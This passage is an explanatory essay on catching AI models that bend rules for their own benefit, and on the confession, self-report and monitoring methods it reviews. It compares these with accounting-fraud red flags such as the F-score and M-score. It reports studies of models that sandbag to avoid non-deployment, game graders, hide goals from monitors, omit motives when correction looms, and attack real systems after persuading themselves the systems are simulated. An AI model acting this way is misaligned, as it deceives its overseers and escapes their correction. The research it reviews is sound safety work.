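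In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. But models trained this way gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so a model can evidently know what its constitution requires without fully adopting it.

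Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*: alignment training often generalises poorly, and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also saw poor generalisation when they trained on cases resembling the test. That training improved the test score but not the audit results. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward, the situation Khursheed and colleagues created.

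Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but motivated reasoning remains a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists it as one of two alignment issues behind incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests. A rule against attacking real systems doesn't restrain a model that can persuade itself that the systems aren't real. Khursheed and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets by arguing that they were simulated.

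### When a principle constrains an interested reader

A rule leaves less room for a convenient reading when it names a particular action that someone else can check. Applying "Never game an evaluation" requires judging what counts as gaming, but a simple program can check "Do not change any file in the test folder" by comparing the folder after the work with a copy stored beforehand. The program doesn't need to ask the model what it meant, and the model can't influence the result as long as it can't alter the stored copy.

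Detailed wording alone doesn't achieve this. The rule against harm anticipated that people would rephrase harmful requests, but the models still had to decide what counted as harm. Precise rules also cover fewer cases. An agent could obey the rule about the folder and still game the tests with a program written only to recognise them. Developers need the general principle for cases they didn't foresee, where interpretation matters most.

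Having someone other than the author apply the principle helps, but an independent judge can still adopt the author's reading if it sees the author's argument. A developer could have the judge record a verdict from the principle and the answer alone, then show it the reasoning and ask again. If the verdict changes from violation to compliance, a stronger model or a person should review the case. This would flag the answers that Howe and Carroll's small monitor got wrong, while keeping any useful evidence in the reasoning. It would catch less if models stopped writing out their justifications. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

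The developer can also settle what a rule means before the model has a stake in the answer. For example, the developer could ask a fresh copy of the model whether "harm" includes financial loss before showing that copy any request about stolen cards. If the model reads the rule broadly in the abstract but narrowly when that benefits it, it understood the rule, and the developer has a written interpretation to hold it to. But if training has already shifted the model's reading in every context, the two answers will agree, and only a reader without that training could notice that both are wrong.

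## Self-reports and confessions

The simplest way to find out whether a model bent a rule is to ask it. People who favour this approach argue that a model is often the best source of information about its own conduct. A reviewer has to search a long program for a shortcut, whereas the model that took it can point to the line. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model reporting on its last answer runs on the same weights and can draw on the activations that produced the answer, including reasoning it never put into words. They don't yet know how much this access improves the reports.

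Supporters claim that developers can make honesty the easiest way for a model to score well when it reports on itself, even if cheating was the easiest way to score well on the task. They don't assume that models are honest by nature.

### How a confession works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's strongest models at the time. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The model lists the stated and implied instructions and goals that its answer should have satisfied, analyses whether it satisfied each one, and notes anything that was doubtful or required a difficult judgment.

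During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it gained by cheating. The reward model has no ground truth about whether the model broke a rule. If the developer had it, they could penalise the breach directly and wouldn't need a confession.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it marked the instruction as not met and wrote that it had tried to match the counts but failed.

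Because the method needs no answer key, Barak and colleagues want to use it throughout reinforcement learning, not only on tasks designed to test honesty. A model trained only on those tasks might learn to be candid only when a task is obviously about honesty.

### The tip-line argument

Barak and colleagues compare confession to an anonymous tip line that a model can use to turn itself in. The model keeps the reward it earned by misbehaving and gets a second reward for reporting the misbehaviour. In the economics of self-reporting, an offender who comes forward usually still faces a reduced penalty. A model that confesses is rewarded instead, so it could benefit from admitting a fault even if nobody would otherwise have found it.

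Barak and colleagues argue that a model can score best by hacking a task and then confessing honestly, even if it could fool both the grader of its answers and the grader of its confessions. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The hack scores better on average. When the model then reports on its work, a false denial might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can easily show how it hacked the tests, and the grader can easily check one specific admission. If the grader accepts an honest admission more than half the time, admitting the hack scores better on average than denying it.

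In general, a model trained this way should learn to confess if

P(grader accepts an honest admission) > P(grader accepts a false denial).

OpenAI tested the idea by using a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The tasks required sentences of particular lengths, and the grader was bad at counting. During training, the model learned tricks such as writing false word counts after its sentences. The grader rated its answers as increasingly accurate while their real accuracy fell. Its confessions improved, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures.

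This is good evidence that confession training can work even when the grader is easy to fool. The experiment was also favourable to the theory, because a miscounted sentence is easy to admit and check. OpenAI didn't repeat it without confession training, so the results don't show how much the model's confessions would have improved anyway as it became familiar with its own tricks.

The inequality is harder to satisfy for subtle faults. Suppose a grader has a 2% chance of noticing that a confession omits such a fault, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking the confession as inaccurate. A confession that omits the fault then passes 98% of the time and an honest one passes 95% of the time, so training would favour omission. A developer could give the grader more computing time than the model, or penalise omissions much more heavily than confusing explanations.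 Both measures help only if the grader sometimes finds the omission.

### What the 4.4% figure counts

Across OpenAI's tests, all designed to induce misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, but Quartz reported it as the share of rule-breaking that the model failed to confess.

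The difference can be large. Suppose 44 of 1,000 answers contain a fault that the model doesn't confess. If 500 of the answers contain a fault, the model has left about 9% of its faults unconfessed. If only 80 do, it has left 55% unconfessed, although the headline figure is still 4.4%. The share of faults left unconfessed is

share of all answers with an unconfessed fault ÷ share of all answers with a fault.

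Misbehaviour was common in OpenAI's tests, which keeps this ratio fairly low. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 evaluations. That leaves one in which it confessed less than half the time. The summary also gives combined results for five tests of hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were fact:

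| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model hallucinated in 42.1% of all cases and failed to confess in 2.9%, so it left about 7% of its hallucinations unconfessed. The four figures add up to 95.3% rather than 100%, and hallucinations made up about 44% of the cases they cover. An overseer would therefore have put the chance of a hallucination at about 44% before reading the confession, 6% if the model confessed to none, and 78% if it confessed to one. An admission was weaker evidence than it might seem because the model also confessed to hallucinations in about a fifth of the cases without one.

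This result is much better than the silent critic would produce. But hallucinations are mostly mistakes the model had no reason to hide, so a developer can't assume the 7% would also apply to motivated errors.

### What training on admissions changes

Confessions may have improved partly because the model became more thorough rather than more honest. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became more likely to say that it had failed an objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure. OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the model's confessions even before training, so training had little concealment to remove.

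Other experiments began with models that did hide things. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model answered wrongly in half of them, and in all of them it answered truthfully when asked whether it had been right. They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden goal, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep the goal secret.

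The original model always denied having a hidden goal. The trained model almost always admitted it, and wrongly claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. The trained model remained as able as the original to carry out the hidden goal and evade a monitor. None of the training examples had involved hidden goals, so the habit of admitting factual errors had carried over to admitting hidden goals.

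Training the model to admit its wrong answers carried over to hidden goals only when it was also trained on the wrong answers themselves. When Li and colleagues trained it on the admissions alone, it revealed no details of its hidden goals on any task, and on two tasks it admitted having one much less often. The original model was already 99% accurate when asked whether a factual answer was right, so training on the admissions alone had little to correct. Training on the wrong answers alone lowered that accuracy to 72%. Admission training appears to generalise when it corrects a model that would otherwise have been dishonest.

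Researchers at Anthropic obtained a similar result by training a model on honest self-reports, which raised its average honesty from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar tests, three of which used models explicitly trained to lie. They also tried a separate output for honest statements, an idea close to OpenAI's. Training the model specifically for this output worked no better than making it more honest in general and then asking it to use the honest format. The model told the same lies in the separate output as in the ordinary one, even though training had rewarded the separate output only for honesty.

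Tests that use models trained to lie are weakened by the possibility that training changed the models' beliefs as well as their words. A model trained to say that a bridge is safe is lying only if it still believes the bridge is unsafe. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that many such models don't hold the contrary belief, so earlier results on detecting their lies are difficult to interpret. The rise from 27% to 52% may therefore include some cases in which the model's belief changed and others in which it stopped lying.

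Another approach trains an agent to raise an alert, without being asked, while it is misbehaving. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) call this self-incrimination in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog. Across 15 test environments, the training reduced the share of runs with a successful and undetected attack from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1 and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with almost no false alarms. Attacks remained about as likely to succeed, so roughly one in nine of GPT-4.1's successful attacks still went unreported.

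Training used only instructed misbehaviour, but the agents also reported misbehaviour that nobody had told them to commit. Self-incrimination and outside monitoring caught different attacks. Monitors about as capable as the agents missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported. No single defence withstood attempts to optimise against it, and combining self-incrimination with monitoring worked best.

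### Faults the model doesn't know about

A model may fail to report a fault because it doesn't know about it. Another experiment in *Spilling the Beans* suggests that training for honesty can't fix this, because it teaches a model to say what it believes, even if the belief is mistaken. Li and colleagues repeated their training with questions so difficult that the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. The model's honesty about hidden goals mostly disappeared when they trained it to report the objective truth about those answers, but most of that honesty returned when they trained it to report what it mistakenly believed.

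Models' explanations of their own decisions can be particularly unreliable. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to decide on loan applications. Each fictional applicant had a stated age, occupation, income and other attributes. The model was not told that the reward depended on only one of them. In the main experiment, the correct decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision, and the researchers rewarded the format and the decision but not the content of the reasoning.

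After about 150 training steps, the model had learned the rule. It followed nationality in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases but never gave nationality as a factor in its reasoning. It mentioned that an applicant was Canadian or American in 44% of cases, usually only when restating the application. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, expenses exceeded income by $1,090. The model treated this shortfall as a minor concern when it recommended approving the Canadian, but as a sign of financial strain when it recommended rejecting the American.

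The reasoning did influence the decision. When the researchers changed the nationality in the application but kept the original reasoning, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The model had learned to write favourable arguments for Canadians and unfavourable ones for Americans, so a reader could follow each argument to its conclusion without discovering that it depended on the applicant's nationality.

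The training didn't reward the model for hiding the rule, but the model may still have avoided mentioning nationality because earlier training had taught it that lenders shouldn't discriminate. The researchers tested this by using more acceptable criteria, such as education, occupation and age. The model learned nearly all of these rules too, and still rarely gave the attribute as a reason, except when it was a positive net income. Training against discrimination can't easily explain why the model didn't mention an applicant's occupation, so the model probably didn't recognise the rule it was following. The evidence is limited to one small model, and the researchers had difficulty deciding when a piece of reasoning had really used an attribute. They also judged only the reasoning that came before each decision and didn't ask the model afterwards which rule it had followed.

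Asking a model directly about its tendencies doesn't work much better. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of how they would behave in a described situation with their actual behaviour. The average correlation was 0.04, which is almost no relationship. Confessing is easier than predicting because the model can look back at what it wrote and did. This suggests that developers should trust a confession about an action, such as deleting a test, more than one about a motive or a general tendency.

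### Faults the model has a reason to hide

A model may also knowingly leave a fault out of its confession to avoid the consequences of admitting it. According to OpenAI, this explained almost none of the missing confessions in its tests. In nearly all of them, the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. However, the tests induced misbehaviour in the answer and weren't designed to give the model a strong reason to hide it afterwards. Anyone reading the confession would also mistake skilful concealment for confusion.

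*Strangers to Themselves* found signs of both problems. A correlation near zero points to ignorance, but the models also tended to understate their harmful behaviour, and ignorance alone would not produce errors that mostly flattered them. Most of the understatement disappeared when the researchers asked each model about AI assistants in general rather than itself. Li and colleagues similarly found that their trained model was least forthcoming when asked whether its conduct was harmful. They suspect that earlier training had made it reluctant to describe itself that way. In both studies, a reluctance to self-incriminate could produce this pattern without any plan to deceive.

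Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested the effect of incriminating content more directly. They asked three open-source reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in more than 99% of the answers to that question. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, that gave a reason to leave Einstein out. One version gave the mild reason that propagandists and pseudoscientists had misused his name. The other gave hatred of humans.

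Both versions usually led the model to leave Einstein out, and the researchers then asked it why he was missing. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted reason 35.3% of the time when it was mild and 5.1% when it was hatred of humans. Qwen3-235B did so 70.9% and 17.9% of the time, respectively. Models often gave a respectable reason instead of the real one, such as wanting to include a wider range of fields.

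Ignorance doesn't explain this difference well. The sentence was in the same place in both versions, so a model that could find the mild reason should have been able to find the hateful one. The models seem to have been less willing to report a reason that made them look bad. A more innocent explanation is that the models hadn't written the hateful sentence, and one that never expressed such views elsewhere might have concluded that the sentence didn't describe its real reason. None of the three had received confession training, so the results don't show whether this tendency would persist after it.

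The most relevant result from OpenAI's work concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In one test, the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues report that confessions in this test appeared to get worse after training, unlike in most of their tests. When they read the apparent failures, they found that most were borderline cases in which the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%.

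The missing detail was the motive, which an overseer needs to tell a motivated error from an honest one. The model may have been hiding its motive. It may equally have been unable to identify the motive, like the model that made the loan decisions, or it may have taken the request to be about what it did, not why. Barak and colleagues point out that a model might honestly answer everything a confession asks for and still omit something nobody thought to ask about. A developer could add a direct question about motive, then check the answer with a stake reversal, repeating the test without the threat to deployment.

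### Whether separate rewards remove the stake

OpenAI's method removes the penalty for confessing during training. If a model misbehaves only because misbehaviour scores well, it loses nothing by admitting it and can earn another reward. This should make confessions useful against ordinary cheating on tests, and the weak-grader experiment supports this.

No matter how generously training rewards confessions, the developer will still want to correct or retrain a model that admits to misalignment. A model that wants to keep its present goals therefore has the same reason to stay silent.

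Supporters reasonably reply that training strengthens the confessions that score well, whatever the model's goals are, so a model that hides faults from a competent grader will gradually lose the habit. By the time the model is in use, it may be honest without weighing the consequences. Lee and colleagues rely on a similar idea. They train an agent to report itself rather than trying to change its goals or make it honest in general, because they think a small, specific habit will be easier to train and harder for the agent to suppress.

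The reply is strongest when the grader can recognise the fault and the model can't tell training from real use. A model that can tell them apart could confess only in training, where confession earns a reward, because admitting a fault in real use leads only to correction. Confession training across many kinds of task makes candour depend less on the subject, but the model may still have other clues to whether it is in training.

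Developers could also restore the penalty for confessing by training a model to have fewer faults to confess. The model can satisfy them by behaving better or by admitting less. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that this kind of training favours both honest, well-behaved models and dishonest, malicious ones. OpenAI avoids this by keeping the rewards separate. But the same pressure can return more slowly if a company compares several versions of a model and releases the one that confesses least. Using an admission to fix the task that rewarded cheating is safer because it doesn't directly reward silence, though a model that wanted to keep cheating would still have a reason not to report the opportunity.

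Chains of thought can provide a second source of evidence. They can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, and in many of the comparisons by Barak and colleagues, a monitor did better with the chain of thought than with the confession. But confessions still work when the model writes no chain of thought. This matters more now than when OpenAI introduced confessions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sandbag without being caught when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

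Astra's reports to users have become more honest over the same period. On coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. These tests compare a model's report with its actions, so they remain useful even if its reasoning reveals less. However, they only detect false claims about actions, and a report could describe every action truthfully but omit the model's reasons for taking it.

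A developer could measure how much a model still has at stake in confessing by varying what it expects to happen afterwards. For example, the developer could plant an opportunity to cheat, then ask for a confession in two versions of the same conversation. The developer would tell the model in one version that any admission will lead to retraining, and in the other that it will not be changed whatever it admits. If the model admits the same cheating less often when it expects retraining, the difference measures how much the prospect of correction suppresses its confessions. A model that recognises the comparison could keep the two rates equal, so the developer also needs other evidence of how often the model cheated.

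## Which red flags predicted accounting fraud

Managers who falsify their accounts rarely admit it, so auditors look for red flags, observable features of a company that they associate with fraud. Accounting researchers can test these flags more thoroughly than AI researchers can yet test signs of motivated error, because regulators have documented hundreds of fraud cases and the companies' accounts remain public. Researchers can therefore compare how often a flag appeared at those companies and at others.

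### The flags auditors trust

The American auditing standard SAS No. 99 listed 42 red flags, grouped by incentive, opportunity and attitude. *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness Of SAS No. 99* (Moyes, 2007) asked auditors to rate each flag from "not effective" to "extremely effective". External and internal auditors both rated the flags about managers' attitudes highest, but their ratings of 17 flags differed significantly.

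Earlier surveys that Moyes reviews found similar disagreement. In 1986, audit partners considered only a third of red flags significant predictors of fraud. In 1989, Pincus found that only half of the auditors she asked used red flag questionnaires. These surveys record what auditors believe, and fraud is rare enough that most auditors have few chances to check their beliefs against experience.

*A decision aid for assessing the likelihood of fraudulent financial reporting* (Bell and Carcello, 2000) compared auditors' judgment with a simple statistical model, using 77 audits of companies with fraudulent accounts and 305 of companies without. The model's risk factors included weak internal controls, rapid growth, managers who put undue emphasis on meeting earnings projections, and managers who had lied to the auditors or been overly evasive. The model was significantly more accurate than practising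 auditors on the fraud cases and not significantly different on the others.

So the auditors in the surveys had reason to care about managers' attitudes, but a formula combined the signs better than auditors did. Evasiveness may look like a stronger sign than it is, because it is easier to recognise once the fraud is known. Fraud cases made up 20% of the sample, a far higher share than among ordinary audit clients, so the result doesn't show how many honest clients the formula would flag for each fraud it caught.

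Decision aids don't always improve auditors' judgment. People tend to give a relevant fact less weight when they see it among irrelevant ones, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, had senior auditors assess the risk of fraud with or without a decision aid. Auditors with the aid lowered their assessments more in response to irrelevant information than those without it.

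Auditors also look for unusual figures by comparing a company's accounts with benchmarks. Brazel, Jones and Lian asked 30 auditing professionals which benchmarks they used, then tested those benchmarks on 429 frauds that the SEC had documented between 1994 and 2014. According to NC State's *Study IDs Best ‘Red Flags’ Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud*, the two most popular were the company's figures from the previous year and the relationships between figures within its own accounts. Neither was a good indicator of fraud, and at times they didn't work at all.

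The best indicator was the difference between a company's revenue growth and that of its industry. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* gives an average difference of 17.2 percentage points for fraudulent companies and 4.8 points for the rest. Industry growth is a better benchmark than the company's revenue from the previous year because managers may have inflated that too, but they can't change their competitors' accounts. Only 40% of the surveyed auditors used industry data.

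Brazel and colleagues also found that some companies committed fraud when revenue was falling across their whole industry, to hide that theirs was falling too. This is evidence against the common belief that companies commit fraud to keep up with their competitors. Comparing the company with its industry would expose this kind of fraud, even though its revenue might not look unusual next to the previous year's.

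Red flags help detect fraud only if someone follows them up. NC State (2025) reports that auditors were less likely to follow up on red flags from data analysis when they hadn't helped develop the tests. An inexpensive intervention significantly improved their performance.

### How the F-score works

The F-score combines several features of a company's accounts into one number. Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011) developed it in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*. They read 2,190 enforcement releases that the SEC issued between 1982 and 2005, and identified 676 companies that had misstated at least one set of quarterly or annual accounts. More than half had misstated their revenue, for instance by recording future sales early or inventing sales. The researchers call these cases misstatements rather than fraud because companies typically neither admit nor deny the SEC's allegations,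 although the SEC acts only when it has established intent or gross negligence.

The F-score includes accruals, the part of a company's earnings that hasn't yet turned into cash. If a company sells $100 of goods on credit, it immediately records $100 of revenue and a $100 receivable, the amount the customer owes. Managers have to estimate how much customers will pay, so they can raise earnings by estimating too high. The F-score measures accruals broadly, as the growth in a company's non-cash operating assets, net of operating liabilities, relative to its total assets.

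Another factor is soft assets, which are all assets except cash and property, plant and equipment. Their value often depends on assumptions and forecasts, so managers of a company with many soft assets have more room to adjust earnings.

The simplest version of the score uses seven variables. Each has a weight, and the calculation starts by adding the weighted variables to a constant:

x = −7.893 + (weight × value, summed over the seven variables).

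The next step turns x into a probability between 0 and 1, and the last compares that probability with the base rate:

p = eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ)

F = p ÷ 0.0037.

The sample contains 133,461 company-years, each of which is one company's accounts for one year. Of these, 494 were misstated, so the base rate is 0.0037. A score of 1 means that a company is as likely to have misstated its accounts as one chosen at random.

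Dechow and colleagues work through the calculation for the energy company Enron in 2000, the year before it collapsed. The table also lists the averages for companies in general.

| Variable | Weight | Average company | Enron, 2000 | Enron's weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals | 0.790 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Growth in receivables | 2.518 | 0.014 | 0.176 | 0.444 |
| Growth in inventory | 1.191 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
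| Soft assets as a share of all assets | 1.979 | 0.518 | 0.800 | 1.583 |
| Growth in cash sales | 0.171 | 0.210 | 1.333 | 0.228 |
| Change in return on assets | −0.932 | −0.010 | −0.013 | 0.012 |
| Issued shares or debt (1 if yes, 0 if no) | 1.029 | 0.825 | 1 | 1.029 |

The last column adds up to 3.318, so x is −4.575 and p is 0.0102. Dividing by 0.0037 gives an F-score of 2.76.

Enron's total accruals were slightly below average. It stood out mainly because soft assets made up 80% of its total assets, compared with an average of 52%, and because customers owed it much more than the year before. Even so, its score implies a probability of only about 1% that the accounts were misstated, so an auditor with no other information would have had little reason to accuse Enron. The example also isn't a real prediction, because 24 of the releases used to develop the score are about Enron.

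### What the score catches and what it flags by mistake

An auditor who uses the F-score has to choose a cutoff above which to investigate. The table shows the results for three cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Misstated company-years flagged | Other company-years flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged company-year is misstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6% | 36.3% | 1.9 | 0.7% |
| 1.85 | 32.6% | 10% | 3.3 | 1.2% |
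| 2.45 | 18.8% | 5% | 3.8 | 1.4% |

With a cutoff of 1, the auditor would investigate 48,621 company-years to find 339 misstatements. Raising the cutoff to 2.45 would double the chance that a flag is correct, but the auditor would miss four out of five misstatements, and almost 99% of the flags would still be false alarms.

The score performed about as poorly on data that wasn't used to develop it. Dechow and colleagues developed a version with data from 1979 to 1998, then tested it on data from 1999 to 2002. With a cutoff of 1, it caught 73.8% of misstatements and flagged 38.3% of other company-years, which again gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9. A flag does make a misstatement more likely, but misstatements are so rare that one remains unlikely even with a ratio of 2 or 4.

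Adding data on changes in the number of employees, the use of leases and the company's stock returns didn't help much either. The proportion of misstatements caught stayed between 67% and 69%.

Refining the measure of accruals sometimes made it worse at identifying misstatements. Honest companies also have accruals, so researchers had tried to estimate the normal amount and treat only the rest as suspicious. The best-known method, the modified Jones model, estimates the normal amount from a company's industry, sales growth and property. Dechow and colleagues compared misstated years with other years at the same companies and calculated a t-statistic for each measure, which is the average difference divided by its standard error. The t-statistic was 4.4 for a simple measure of accruals, 3.1 for the modified Jones model, and 2.6 when the model was also adjusted for profitability. Dechow and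 colleagues suspect that the estimates of normal accruals introduced too much error.

One refined measure did better, with a t-statistic of 5.9. It compares accruals with the company's cash flows in the previous, current and following years. A version that ignored whether accruals were higher or lower than expected had a t-statistic of only 1.4. Inflated accruals tend to reverse later, and a measure that ignores direction counts the reversal as suspicious too. As with other motivated errors, much of the information was in the direction. But auditors can't use this measure while a fraud is under way, because it needs the following year's cash flows.

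The flags also appeared before the misstatements did. Accruals were about as high in the years before a misstatement as in the misstated years themselves, and the average F-score was already about 1.5. It peaked at about 1.9 during the misstatement and fell to about 1 afterwards. Dechow and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The managers may first have stretched the accounting rules without breaking them.
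- They may already have been breaking the rules in ways the SEC couldn't identify or prove.
- They may simply have invested too much because they expected growth that never came, and turned to manipulation when it didn't.

The first and third explanations make a high score a useful early warning. They also mean that some of the companies it flags are still honest.

### What a false alarm costs

Whether a score with so many false alarms is useful depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If an investigation costs $1 and always finds a misstatement when there is one, an auditor using a cutoff of 1 spends $48,621 to find 339 misstatements, or $143 each. Dechow and colleagues conclude that the auditor should use this cutoff if missing a misstatement costs at least $143.

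But at $143 those investigations only break even, and another cutoff may be better. With a cutoff of 2.45, the auditor spends $73 for each misstatement found. Lowering the cutoff to 1 finds 246 more misstatements but requires 41,863 more investigations, or $170 for each additional misstatement. If missing a misstatement costs $143, the auditor would do better to keep the higher cutoff, even though many misstatements will go unnoticed.

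*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2022) estimated the costs and benefits of seven fraud prediction models. Even the best models produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud they caught. All seven were too expensive for auditors, even when applied only to groups of companies in which misreporting was more likely.

The results were better for people for whom responding to a flag costs less. Investors made a net gain with two of the models, the F-score with a high cutoff and the M-score, which uses eight financial variables, including sales growth, profit margins, accruals and how long customers take to pay. Several models were also worthwhile for regulators, who can investigate only a limited number of companies, and whose wrong suspicions reduce a company's market value relatively little. Beneish developed the M-score in the 1990s, so it would be useful for other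 researchers to repeat the comparison.

Legal risk also made auditors reluctant to use the M-score. In an article from the Kelley School of Business, Beneish recalls consulting for the audit firm Arthur Andersen, where the M-score flagged Enron, an Andersen client, before the scandal. Lawyers at Andersen and other audit firms were unwilling to let auditors use such models because they worried about lawsuits over companies flagged by mistake. Beneish tried to improve the M-score for auditors but couldn't catch more frauds without also raising more false alarms.

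Newer models seem to have the same problem. According to the Kelley School of Business, they nearly doubled the M-score's success rate but raised many more false alarms. In Beneish's illustration, 60 of 10,000 companies are committing fraud. A newer model catches 42 of them (70%) but also flags 3,976 of the honest companies (40%), so only about 1% of the flagged companies are fraudulent.

Beneish argues that researchers have made new models look better than they are by relying on measures such as AUROC, which don't depend on how rare fraud is. A yes-or-no flag with the rates in Beneish's illustration has an AUROC of 0.65, better than the 0.5 from chance. It would have the same AUROC if half of all companies were fraudulent, but then 64% of its flags would be right instead of 1%. Beneish expects this problem to matter more as researchers turn to data mining and machine learning, which make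 it easier to produce models with high AUROCs.

A false alarm also costs less if the first response is cheap. The estimates for auditors assume that they must investigate every flagged company carefully. Dechow and colleagues instead describe the F-score as a first-pass screen to help decide which companies to examine more closely. Auditors can then reserve the expensive investigation for companies that also show an independent sign of fraud.

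### Signs that managers don't write

The F-score relies mainly on figures prepared by managers. Some of the more promising red flags come from comparing those figures with information that's harder to falsify.

One is a mismatch between a company's reported growth and its physical size:

mismatch = growth in revenue − growth in a physical measure.

Dechow and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman examined 50 companies that had faced SEC enforcement. The study compared each company's financial growth with its growth in measures such as employees, patents and products. If revenue rises by 30% while the number of employees falls by 10%, for example, the gap is 40 percentage points. The gap differed significantly between these companies and others. One of the 50, Del Global Technologies, had reported a doubling of its profitability while it was laying off staff.

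Physical measures can also expose a particular false claim. In the Journal of Accountancy, Brazel gives the example of a company that rents too little warehouse space for the inventory it claims to own. The company can invent inventory with just an accounting entry, but it would have to pay for a warehouse to match, and the landlord would have a record of the lease. About half of auditors used nonfinancial measures of some kind when the article appeared.

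The evidence for employee numbers as a red flag is mixed. Dechow and colleagues subtracted growth in a company's assets from growth in its workforce. The difference averaged −22% in misstated years and −9% across companies in general, as one would expect if managers were inflating assets but not headcount. But when the researchers compared misstated years with the same companies' earlier years, the difference was less negative in the misstated years. The measure also dropped out of the F-score when they used only data from before 1999. A company can cut staff or buy assets for many honest reasons, so the mismatch is probably most useful when an auditor can ask what explains it.

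Audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors ask for before a company publishes its accounts, give a different kind of outside evidence. In *Does Auditing Reduce Bias in Financial Reporting?* (1994), Kinney and Martin reviewed studies of these adjustments and found that most reduced reported income. Most of the errors in the managers' original figures had therefore made the managers look better.

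Corrections at most companies reduce income. That fits motivated error, but auditors may also look harder for overstatements because investors are more likely to sue over them. An auditor should therefore be suspicious only when one company's corrections are larger or more one-sided than usual.

A third source is people who know what happened. The SEC finds companies to review partly through anonymous tips and news reports, and Dechow and colleagues note that insiders often report problems to it directly. In a 2010 study of large American companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a major part in exposing fraud, alongside the auditors and securities regulators whose job it is. Tips are also the most common means of detection in the cases that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects from its members, although most of those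 cases involve employee theft rather than false accounts.

An informant can report the motive or instruction behind an accounting entry, which financial ratios can't show. Informants can also be mistaken or have a grudge. Studies that start from proven frauds show how many began with a tip, but not how many tips were false, so they can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for tips. They also can't show how many employees knew about a fraud and stayed silent.

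### Frauds that nobody caught

All of these tests treat a company as honest unless someone caught it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, tried to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. The share of companies that commit fraud is

P(fraud) = P(fraud and caught) ÷ P(caught, given fraud).

Researchers can observe the share of companies that commit fraud and get caught, but not the chance that a company committing fraud is caught. To estimate that chance, Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large public companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers had reason to examine these companies closely. The researchers counted only frauds that began before the extra scrutiny, so the scrutiny couldn't have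 deterred them.

Suppose this scrutiny exposed fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at 1% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, at least 3% of the other companies were committing it, so ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of them. The share caught would be lower if the extra scrutiny also missed some frauds.

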